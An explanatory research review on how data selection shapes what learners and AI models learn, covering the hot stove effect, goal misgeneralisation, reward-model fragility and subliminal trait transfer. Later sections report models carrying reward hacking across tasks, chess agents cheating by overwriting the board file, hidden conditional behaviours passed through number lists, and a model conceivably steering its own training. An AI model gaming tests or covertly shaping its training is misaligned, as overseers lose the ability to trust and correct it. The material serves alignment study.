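Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove avoids cold stoves as well as hot ones. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the "hot stove effect" after this remark. They argue that repeating what has worked produces a bias against risky and novel options, which can look worse at first than they are. The 87% of learners who end up with the safe option follow a rule that compares only averages and gives no credit for safety, yet they look risk-averse. People usually attribute such caution to a trait, such as risk aversion or an unwillingness to change.

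An aversion of this kind may not count as a value by the standard set out earlier. It survives any amount of further training on the learner's own choices, but enough forced trials would end it.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that try a disliked option less often but don't avoid it completely. These learners still become biased, because they collect more data on the options they like and so correct high estimates faster than low ones.

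People do not always show the effect. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert gave participants options whose payoffs changed over time, and the typical participant did not become risk-averse. When payoffs change, there is more reason to retry an option that once went badly.

Beliefs about other people can go uncorrected in the same way. Suppose a shopkeeper never cuts prices because she believes that doing so would start a price war with the shop across the street. The belief may be false, but she will never see anything that contradicts it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a self-confirming equilibrium as a situation in which each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens but can be wrong about what would happen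 if players acted differently.

In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (2021), Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack study a learner whose initial beliefs rule out the truth. Roughly, they show that the learner can settle on an action only if it is the best choice under whichever of the learner's theories best fit the data that action produces. Several actions may meet this condition. If one meets a stricter version of it, some initial beliefs make the learner almost certain to settle on that action, so whoever sets the initial beliefs may be able to choose the outcome.

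### Which beans to eat

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested the asymmetry on people with a computer game called BeanFest. Its 36 beans varied in shape, from circular to oblong, and in their number of speckles. Eating a bean raised or lowered the player's energy by 10 points, and every turn used up 1 point. Players found out what a bean did only if they ate it. The researchers arranged the good and bad beans so that no simple rule, such as "avoid speckles", would work.

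In the first experiment, 88 students encountered each bean three times and could earn up to $5, depending on how much energy they had left. They then judged beans as good or bad, with no feedback and nothing at stake. They correctly judged 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. During the game they had learned to avoid bad beans, but they ate no more of the good ones at the end than at the beginning.

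Half of the 52 beans in the final test were new. Students called 46% of the new beans good when the nearest familiar bean was good, 39% when a good and a bad bean were equally near, and 29% when the nearest was bad. Their attitudes therefore extended to beans they had never seen, and bad beans had more influence than good ones.

The second experiment tested whether the asymmetry in learning arose because people pay more attention to bad results. Some of its 208 participants saw what each rejected bean would have done. They learned about good and bad beans equally well, while those who got feedback only on the beans they chose showed a large asymmetry, so the choice of data caused this difference. It did not fully explain the harsh judgements of new beans, which persisted even among participants with full feedback. People also seem to give extra weight to a resemblance to something bad.

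A neural network helps separate these two causes. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003) trained one on the same beans. With feedback on every bean, it made no mistakes. When it learned only from beans it "ate", it identified nearly all the bad beans but only 70% of the good ones. It also judged new beans too harshly, but no more than its mistakes about familiar beans would predict.

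Fazio and colleagues also changed how willing people were to take risks. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 points for choosing a good bean and lost 2 for choosing a bad one. The others gained 2 for a good bean and lost 10 for a bad one. The first group chose beans on 73% of turns and the second on 63%. Both groups knew the bad beans better than the good ones, but the gap was significantly smaller in the first group.

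In the last experiment, 75 participants read notes, supposedly by earlier players, about circular beans with few speckles. The notes recommended these beans to some participants and warned others against them, and for some participants in each group the advice was false. Those who had read a false recommendation tried the beans, and by the fourth encounter they avoided them as often as people who had read a true warning. Those who had read a false warning mostly stayed away, and many still misjudged the beans at the end. The advice had to be convincing. An earlier version with milder wording had no overall effect, although the half of the participants who initially followed the advice showed the same pattern.

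### Training on comparisons of a model's own answers

Developers often train language models in rounds, with each round's model writing the answers that people compare in the next. Chen and colleagues extend their formula for the effect of sampling to this loop:

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\,\exp(\beta P\mu_t), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

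As before, *P*μ_t gives each answer's chance of beating a random draw from the sample, and a larger β means stronger training. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the reference policy follows the current model. When α is 0, the reference stays fixed, and when α is 1, each round's reference is the latest model. The number λ is the share of compared answers that come from the current model, and the rest come from a fixed outside source, π₀.

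Take two answers, and suppose people prefer answer 1 in 60% of comparisons. Its win rate is then 0.1 higher than that of answer 2, whatever the sample. If β is 5, each round adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A fraction α of the previous round's total carries over. Starting from an even split, with a fixed reference π_ref that is also even, answer 1's share develops like this:

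| α | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 62% | 96% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 62% | 99.3% | 100% |

With α at 0.9, the total approaches 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, which makes answer 1 about 148 times as common as answer 2. People still prefer answer 2 in 40% of comparisons, but the model hardly ever gives it.

Chen and colleagues prove that this collapse is general when preferences meet a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity. With α at 1, the top answer eventually takes all the probability. With α below 1, they prove a minimum share for the top answer that approaches 100% as βλ/(1 − α) grows. For the two answers with α at 0.9 and λ at 0.5, this minimum guarantees nothing, although the true share is 99.3%. Chen and colleagues also argue that a more diverse reference policy can't fundamentally prevent the concentration.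 In the example, the concentration occurs even though the fixed reference is an even split. But if the reference gave answer 2 about 148 times as often as answer 1, the result with α at 0.9 would be an even split.

In this collapse, unlike in the hot stove effect, the model is right about which answer most people prefer. The formula assumes unlimited comparisons, so even a very rare answer gets an accurate win rate. If comparisons were limited, people would seldom see an answer the model had almost stopped giving, so the loop could also preserve early mistakes.

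If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1, each with probability 1/2 + *a*. When answer 1 becomes common, answer 3 wins more of its comparisons and takes over, which in turn helps answer 2. If the fixed reference and the outside source give all three answers equally often, an equal split is a possible resting point. Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable, and that policies starting near it keep oscillating, if

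$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

The left side is the square of the factor by which a small departure from the equal split is multiplied each round. When *a* is 0.2, β is 5 and the model supplies all the answers, an α of 0.9 makes the left side 1.14, so departures grow by about 7% per round. With α at 0.5, the left side is 0.58 and departures shrink by about 24% per round. In the oscillating case, the answer the finished model favours depends on the round in which its developers stop.

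Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a single stable outcome from any starting point, for any preferences:

$$\alpha + \frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\big\lVert P - \tfrac12 \big\rVert < 1$$

Here the double bars measure the size of the matrix of departures from an even 50–50 preference. In the example with three answers and λ at 1, α must be below about 0.13. Instability near the equal split begins only when α reaches about 0.82, so neither result applies to values in between.

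To test less artificial preferences, they ran the formula for 3,000 rounds on each case they had built from HelpSteer ratings, with four answers per prompt. In the cases with cycles, oscillation became stronger on average as α or βλ increased, though the cases varied widely. In the strongly transitive cases, a high value of either made the policy choose one answer almost every time. These experiments suggest that the results don't depend on specially constructed preferences. But they didn't involve training a language model, so they don't show how quickly a real one would collapse or whether its developers would intervene first.

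In principle, a model that understood how its answers affect its later training might also steer this process deliberately.

### The cost of continued trials

The learner with the risky option would make fewer mistakes if it had to try the option a set number of times before judging it. It could also be optimistic, starting with an imaginary credit of 10 points and quitting only when the credit and its real winnings together reach zero. The probability that it abandons the good option is then *q*¹⁰, or about 14%. The table compares these rules. The mildly bad option wins 30% of the time, and the terrible one always pays −1.

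| Rule | Abandons the good option | Average loss on the mildly bad option | Loss on the terrible option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trial | 87% | 0.7 | 1 |
| 10 forced trials | 66% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 100 forced trials | 17% | about 12 | 100 |
| Credit of 10 points | 14% | 10 | 10 |

Optimism does about as well as 100 forced trials at finding the good option. It also limits the loss to 10 points however bad the option turns out to be, while forced trials continue even when every result is terrible. BeanFest players who believed the false recommendation similarly lost energy on only a few bad beans before they learned the truth. The training method XPO relies on the same kind of optimism. None of these rules is suitable when a single bad trial could be catastrophic.

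A learner can also make occasional random trials indefinitely. If it tries the risky option in 1% of rounds regardless of its current estimate, its average for that option will eventually approach the true value. But it will also keep trying options it already knows to be bad. Denrell and March found a similar trade-off for learners that adapt slowly or remember past results less reliably. These learners try risky and new options more, but they also stay longer with poor ones.

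The right amount of exploration depends on the task. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on its own journeys through a simulated maze with 127 locations, one of which held a reward. At each exploratory step, the agent switched to seeking the reward with a fixed probability. They varied only this probability and kept the reward, network and training method the same. Agents reached the reward fastest when the probability was about 2.5% to 5%. At zero, they learned the maze well but didn't go back to the reward. At high values, they often failed to learn where the reward was, because they relied on incomplete maps of its location and rarely went anywhere that would have corrected them.

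In the pricing problem, how much a seller loses while learning depends on what the seller already knows. If only two demand curves are possible, a seller can learn which is true exponentially fast by always avoiding prices at which the two curves predict nearly the same demand. Harrison and colleagues prove that two modified versions of the short-sighted policy keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. In *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, Keskin and Zeevi (2014) show that if the seller knows nothing about the parameters of a linear demand curve, the smallest achievable loss grows with the square root of the number of periods. A hundred times as many periods therefore means about ten times the total loss, though the loss per period still falls.

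A learner can learn about options it hasn't tried if someone else supplies the data. In BeanFest, feedback on rejected beans removed the learning asymmetry completely, but somebody had to know what those beans would have done. For a language model, people would have to compare answers that the model rarely writes, and whoever supplies those answers decides which alternatives people consider.

Outside answers can stop a model's preferences from cycling. In the example with three answers and α at 0.9, replacing 30% of the model's answers with an even mix from outside is enough to make small departures shrink instead of grow. Outside answers are less effective against collapse. With two answers and the same α, the stability condition holds if 70% of the compared answers come from outside, but the policy still settles at 99.3% for answer 1. Keeping the reference policy fixed would hold answer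 1 at 62%, but it would also tie every later model to the first model's behavior.

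## Goals that the training situations do not tell apart

Developers can add answers that a model rarely writes, but only to prompts that someone has included. Whole situations can also be missing from the data. The log of 100 choices covered the situation and lacked only records of action C. Another learner might try every action in every training situation, estimate all of them correctly, and still learn the wrong goal. This can happen when two goals lead to the same actions throughout training but to different actions in a situation that training never included.

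The usual example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. Nothing else earns points. Suppose the coin is always at the right-hand end in training, and compare two agents that are equally good at surviving:

| Agent's goal | Reward with the coin at the right-hand end | Reward with the coin elsewhere |
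|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Go right | 10 | 10 if the coin happens to be in the way, otherwise 0 |

If training includes only levels of the first kind, the two agents earn the same reward, so the reward favours neither goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training under it may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. By contrast, an agent that falls into the lava on a new level lacks skill.

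### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on images of randomly generated levels, so the agents could not memorise a route. The coin was always at the end of the level, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to a random accessible place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

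An agent that ignores the coin can still bump into it, so a raw success rate is misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this predicted, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

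When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. Doing so in a larger share of levels increased this further.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent's value estimates matched the goal it pursued. The training algorithm had produced both a policy and a network that estimates future reward. The estimates were high near the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and highest just before the end wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although its value estimates were lower on the other side. Someone inferring the agent's goal from its value estimates would have wrongly concluded that the goal was to reach the wall.

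Training can fail to tell two goals apart even when they earn slightly different rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but a shielded agent destroys the next monster that hits it. The best plan is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, and then apples.

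The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left it with fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Ending the episodes early was enough to make the 25-step agent overvalue shields, even though the reward was the same throughout and the agent had sometimes earned points for eating apples during training.

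These cases show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. In the forum discussion *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the researchers recalls attempts that didn't work. In one, they suspected that a language model that had learned to summarise news might treat stating facts as important, and so invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. The model sometimes did so, but its behaviour seemed merely strange, with no sign of a coherent wrong goal.

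### Learned rewards have the same gap

Learning the reward from people's comparisons doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose one reward model gives 10 points for touching the coin and another gives 10 for touching the end wall. If the coin is always at the wall, both models give every recording the same total. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on these totals, so the two models predict the same probabilities and fit any number of comparisons equally well.

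*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found this kind of ambiguity in small grid worlds. A reward model trained on an expert's behaviour closely matched the true reward on that behaviour but gave significantly different outputs in a changed environment. Adding a second goal block distorted the model's outputs, but they still led to a good policy. In another case, the learned reward would have drawn an agent towards an object that destroyed the goal.

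Such errors can go unnoticed while the agent trained alongside the reward model behaves well. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for them by freezing the reward model and using it to train a new agent from scratch. They call it a relearning failure when the new agent does badly by the true reward.

In one experiment, the original agent learned to make the simulated robot Cheetah run. It alternated between practising and supplying recordings for comparison. A program compared them using the true reward, which rules out disagreement between human judges as a cause. The researchers varied the total amount of practice, up to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each amount, they trained ten reward models and used each one to train five new agents.

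More practice improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. With 8 million steps of practice, the comparisons came mostly from skilled running, while with 1 million they covered good and bad running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained mostly on skilled running gives poor guidance to a new agent, whose first movements are random. A curator who kept only high-quality recordings could therefore end up with a reward model that works for the current agent but fails for a new one.

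In a simpler task, an agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agent rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, where the reward model sometimes gave unjustified high scores. Some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward close to zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging hardly affected the original agent, so testing only that agent would not have revealed the improvement.

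Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, but it would not help if all five had settled on the wall instead of the coin. The Cheetah result may not hold for every task, since more practice did not significantly increase relearning failures in the researchers' simpler tasks.

### What decides between the goals?

If a curator leaves out every level with a moved coin, an agent can learn "go right" as its goal, but it won't necessarily do so. Shah and colleagues attribute which goal an agent learns to chance, such as the network's random starting weights, and to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to learn some patterns more easily than others. Langosco and colleagues got consistent results with several random seeds, which suggests that chance was not the main factor in their experiments. They expect agents to favour goals that are simpler to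 learn or that provide more frequent feedback than the intended one.

It is hard to guess these tendencies in advance. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young also trained agents that saw mazes as images in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but found that shape usually mattered more.

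Brown and Young trained each agent to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. After training, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Training had not determined these choices, but they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a single score per object to three quarters of an agent's choices, and these scores predicted its preference in about 90% of the clear cases among the rest.

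Agents did not always prefer shape to colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. Preferences from earlier training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds.

The researchers explain much of this with a model in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If training on a goal *g* always raises the goal's value to 1, the value of any other object or feature *o* changes according to

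$$V_{\text{new}}(o) = V_{\text{old}}(o) + \big(1 - V_{\text{old}}(g)\big)\,\frac{K(o,g)}{K(g,g)}$$

where *K* measures how similar two things are for the network. Brown and Young estimated *K* from the agents' choices. For a red cross, *K*(*g*,*g*) is 12.6, and the similarity between the cross shape and the whole object is 8.5. Starting from zero, training on a red cross therefore gives the shape a value of 8.5/12.6, or 0.67, and leaves 0.33 for the colour. Applying the formula to other sequences gives:

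| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

In the second row, the agent already likes red when it meets the red cross, so it has less to learn about crosses. The real agents showed the same pattern. The last two rows have the same two tasks and rewards, but the formula predicts that the first of these agents will prefer a black diamond to a black cross and the second will prefer the cross. A curator could change an agent's preferences just by reordering its training.

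The order of the training stages had a limited effect, however. The full model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 87.1% for a version that ignored the order and 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage. Knowing what the earlier stages contained therefore improved predictions much more than knowing their order. The experiments used one small network design and one random seed per agent. For that network, Brown and Young could predict which of the available goals an agent would favour, and a curator who could train enough copies of a learner might do the same.

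### Language models bring associations with them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses CoinRun as its example, but today's agents are often language models, which are trained on a great deal of text before they receive any reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one such agent in grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In other tests the key was useless, including one with two equally short routes and a key on only one of them. Useless keys systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. One conjecture is that this happened because keys usually mean progress in the games described in language models' training text.

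Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in a game where agents earned reward for opening chests. Agents trained with plenty of chests and few keys went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need when keys were plentiful. The training levels had made keys valuable, but nobody had chosen data about keys for the language model's task, so its association probably came from much earlier training.

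A model rewarded for exploiting a flaw in one programming test might learn to exploit only that flaw or to look for flaws in general. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* found that models that succeeded at one exploit generally did better at others too. How readily models carry cheating over to new problems also depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so much more readily after fine-tuning than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. But Qwen models did carry cheating over to ordinary programming benchmarks in the Countdown-Code experiments, so the model family is not the only factor.

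Developers might try to set such tendencies in advance by choosing earlier training text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested this on a model similar in size to o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, a second on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then had the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning but no safety training.

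On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy that had read about good behaviour scored best and the copy that had read about bad behaviour scored worst, as expected. These differences largely disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the two copies with extra documents mostly scored about the same, and on one benchmark the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better. When the three copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

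Brown and Young's early goals lasted better than this, possibly because both of their training stages rewarded the agent's own behaviour in the same kind of maze, whereas the documents only described what other AI systems did. OpenAI also notes that there may have been too little text and that other kinds of document might work better. For now, the experiment is evidence against assuming that a curator can choose a model's later goals by giving it suitable stories.

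### How many distinguishing situations are enough?

The 2% result in CoinRun suggests that a few well-chosen levels can determine which goal an agent learns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested how general this is in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the rival goal perfectly there and still fall short on the intended one.

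Their first theorem shows why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out a wrong goal. Suppose the total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels is distinguishing. An agent with the wrong goal can do perfectly on all the other levels and lose at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops once the agent is good enough, say within ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop with an agent that has the wrong goal.

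If a CoinRun agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 55% of the levels where the coin has been moved, and 2% of training levels have a moved coin, the agent loses only about 0.9% of the available reward. Training that stopped within 1% of the best score could therefore leave the agent always running right. The agents trained by Langosco and colleagues mostly learned to go for the coin anyway, so training can respond to such a small difference, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

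Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share in three maze games, using ordinary training on randomly drawn levels. The table shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels was enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation, with the CoinRun result for comparison:

| Game | Intended goal | Rival goal | Share that was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Go right | 2%, the smallest share tested |
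| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In some games, an agent can learn the intended goal from a few training situations where that goal and another call for different actions, but in other games a few are not enough. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, an agent could find it elsewhere in one level out of a hundred and still learn to head for the corner.

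Training can make better use of rare levels by repeating those where the agent has the highest regret, which is the gap between its reward and the best possible reward on a level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so training keeps repeating those levels until the agent stops ignoring the cheese. The second theorem is that if training brings the agent's worst regret within ε of the lowest achievable value, the agent loses at most ε under any later mix of the same possible levels.

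In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best method calculated regret exactly and worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Exact regret is rarely available in practice, and estimates can be wrong. In the keys game, one method that estimated regret from the agent's best past score did worse than ordinary training, because the agent seldom reached a high score by chance and so the method underestimated its regret.

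Both ordinary and regret-based training rely on a correct reward in the unusual levels, and a person or program has to produce those levels, which is difficult when nobody has thought of the relevant difference. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life, which it always did by booking restaurants. Its training data fit both the goal of booking restaurants and the goal of arranging what the user preferred, and its developers would have had no obvious reason to include a pandemic.

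An algorithm that changes levels at random can sometimes find a distinguishing level that the developers overlooked. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that this could prevent goal misgeneralisation even when the original training set had no distinguishing levels, as long as the permitted changes could create them. In the corner game, a training algorithm that is free to move the cheese could remove the ambiguity even if the curator always puts the cheese in the corner.

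## What the generating model and its instructions pass on

A curator could train two models on the same situations, check that every answer is acceptable, and still get models that behave differently. Language models now write much of the text used to train other models, and in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on a trait even when it contains no mention of that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

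In the basic experiment, researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. A program discards replies that contain anything other than numbers in the requested format. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, then trains on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's.

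In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats. A student that could adjust all of its weights named cats 3% of the time. A student that trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that can change each weight matrix in just one direction, named cats 87% of the time. The researchers reported each type of student at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so 87% is closer to a maximum than to a typical result.

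### The same prompts answered by two models

A fondness for cats is harmless and easy to produce with a prompt. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether unrelated data can pass on more complex traits. They trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, then had it and a copy of the same model without that training answer the same 11,000 unrelated instructions. They filtered out anything about spelling or counting, then trained one student on each set of answers with identical settings.

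| Model | Letter-counting accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% |
| Student of the untrained copy | 26.6% |
| Student of the letter-counting teacher | 44.1% |

The two datasets differed only in which model wrote the answers, so this is unusually direct evidence that the source of the data matters. However, it concerns a skill rather than values.

Their chess experiment comes closer to testing values. An agent plays a chess program that it can beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that records the board. The researchers altered a teacher's internal activity so that it nearly always cheated, had it write 100,000 lists of numbers, and trained three students on them. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been altered to cheat. The three students learned from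 the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which contain much more information than the finished lists, so the effect might be weaker if a curator publishes only text.

Unrelated data can pass on a behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its lists of numbers, again using the teacher's probabilities, answered in French on 23.5% of those prompts and never on prompts with men's names or no names. When students learned from the text alone, the researchers needed 4.5 million lists to pass on the behaviour, and the rate peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5%.

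### Why matching unrelated outputs can transfer a trait

Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step, ε*d*, in the direction *d* that strengthens the trait fastest. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the output for some unrelated input depends on the weights. The teacher's output for that input changes by about ε*Jd*. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

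$$\Delta\theta = \eta J^{\top}(\epsilon J d)$$

and the strength of its trait changes by about

$$d^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\epsilon\,\lVert Jd\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

So imitating the teacher on any input can strengthen the trait or leave it alone, but can't weaken it.

A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates this guarantee and why it depends on a shared starting point. Both weights start at zero, the strength of the trait is *a* + 2*b*, and the output for an unrelated input is *a* + *b*. Training raises the teacher's *a* by 0.1 and its *b* by 0.2, which raises the trait by 0.5 and the unrelated output by 0.3. To match that output, a student that starts from the same model raises both weights by 0.15, so its trait rises by 0.45. If a different student's output for the same input is *a* − *b*, it produces the same 0.3 by raising *a* by 0.15 and lowering *b* by 0.15, so its trait falls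 by 0.15.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) develops this kind of argument for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher trains on labelled digits, while the student is trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student still learns to recognise digits much better than chance, provided it started from the same weights as the teacher. The argument's strict guarantee covers only single small training steps. Over longer training, part of the effect persists, but other terms can work against it.

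*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete explanation for language models. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, which researchers can extract as a steering vector. Training a student on lists of numbers the teacher wrote gives it a similar shift. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote the lists, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Of the 16 animals they tested, four had vectors that couldn't make the original model prefer them, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

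A single vector seems to explain preferences better than skills. In one set-up tested by Dubiński and colleagues, the letter-counting student scored 59.8%, while the best vector they could train directly for the task scored 48.8%. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the student scored 11.1% and the vector scored 0%.

### When the effect fails

A student built on a different model usually learns little or nothing. When Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron on the letter-counting teacher's answers, its accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% after training on the untrained copy's answers. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

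Even with a shared base model, the original method is unreliable. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that instructing the teacher had a clear effect in only one of four models and failed for whole statements such as "AI is superior to humans". Adding a trained steering vector to the teacher passed on animal preferences in all four models and made the statements more probable, though still unlikely.

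The students' preferences can also depend heavily on context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), students trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher with one of three system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The researchers then asked about favourite animals under each prompt. These are the shares of answers that named wolves, for adapters of rank 32:

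| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| No prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| A ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student in the last row almost always named wolves under one prompt and almost never under another. A preference that depends this much on a line of introductory text is hardly a value in the sense of something a system consistently favours. It could still affect many people if the developer deploys the model with its training prompt.

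Feng and colleagues found that subliminal learning does not require adapters, since students that trained all of their weights also acquired preferences when given 500,000 lists. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was a by-product of adapters, because it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when students trained all of their weights. But their comparison used one learning rate for every rank, which was too low for the smallest adapters. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, students with the smallest adapters acquired the strongest preferences. A plain optimiser also worked when there was enough varied data, although Blank and colleagues had argued that the effect requires one that adapts its step size for each weight.

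An auditor therefore can't clear a dataset just because one student trained on it turned out normal, since the same lists may have no effect in one training run and a large effect in another. Morgulis and Hewitt checked the data more directly by freezing a model and training a single steering vector to make it predict the suspect numbers. The trained vector closely matched the one added to the teacher, and another language model could use the trained vector to describe the hidden bias in words. They tested this on data from steered teachers, which probably contAins a clearer signal than data from instructed ones.

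### Selecting comparisons that people have already made

A curator may not need a model to write anything. In logit-linear selection, a method that Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026, the curator takes an existing set of comparisons and keeps those that a particular instruction would help to explain. For a prompt *x* with preferred answer *y*⁺ and rejected answer *y*⁻, the score under an instruction *s* is

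$$w = \ln\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x,s)}{\pi(y^{-}\mid x,s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}$$

where π is the model that does the scoring. If the preferred answer is normally twice as likely as the rejected one, and three times as likely when the model has been told to love owls, the score is ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41. No answer needs to mention an owl.

Feng and colleagues applied this to four public preference datasets, including posts from Stack Exchange, and trained a small model with DPO on high-scoring pairs. Under some training settings, the model acquired a fondness for owls that showed up in its stories. On one dataset, it barely did so when the penalty for moving away from the reference policy was weak. The curator in this method doesn't change any answers or labels. However, the same model scored the pairs and trained on them, so the result doesn't show that a curator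 could influence an unfamiliar model in this way.

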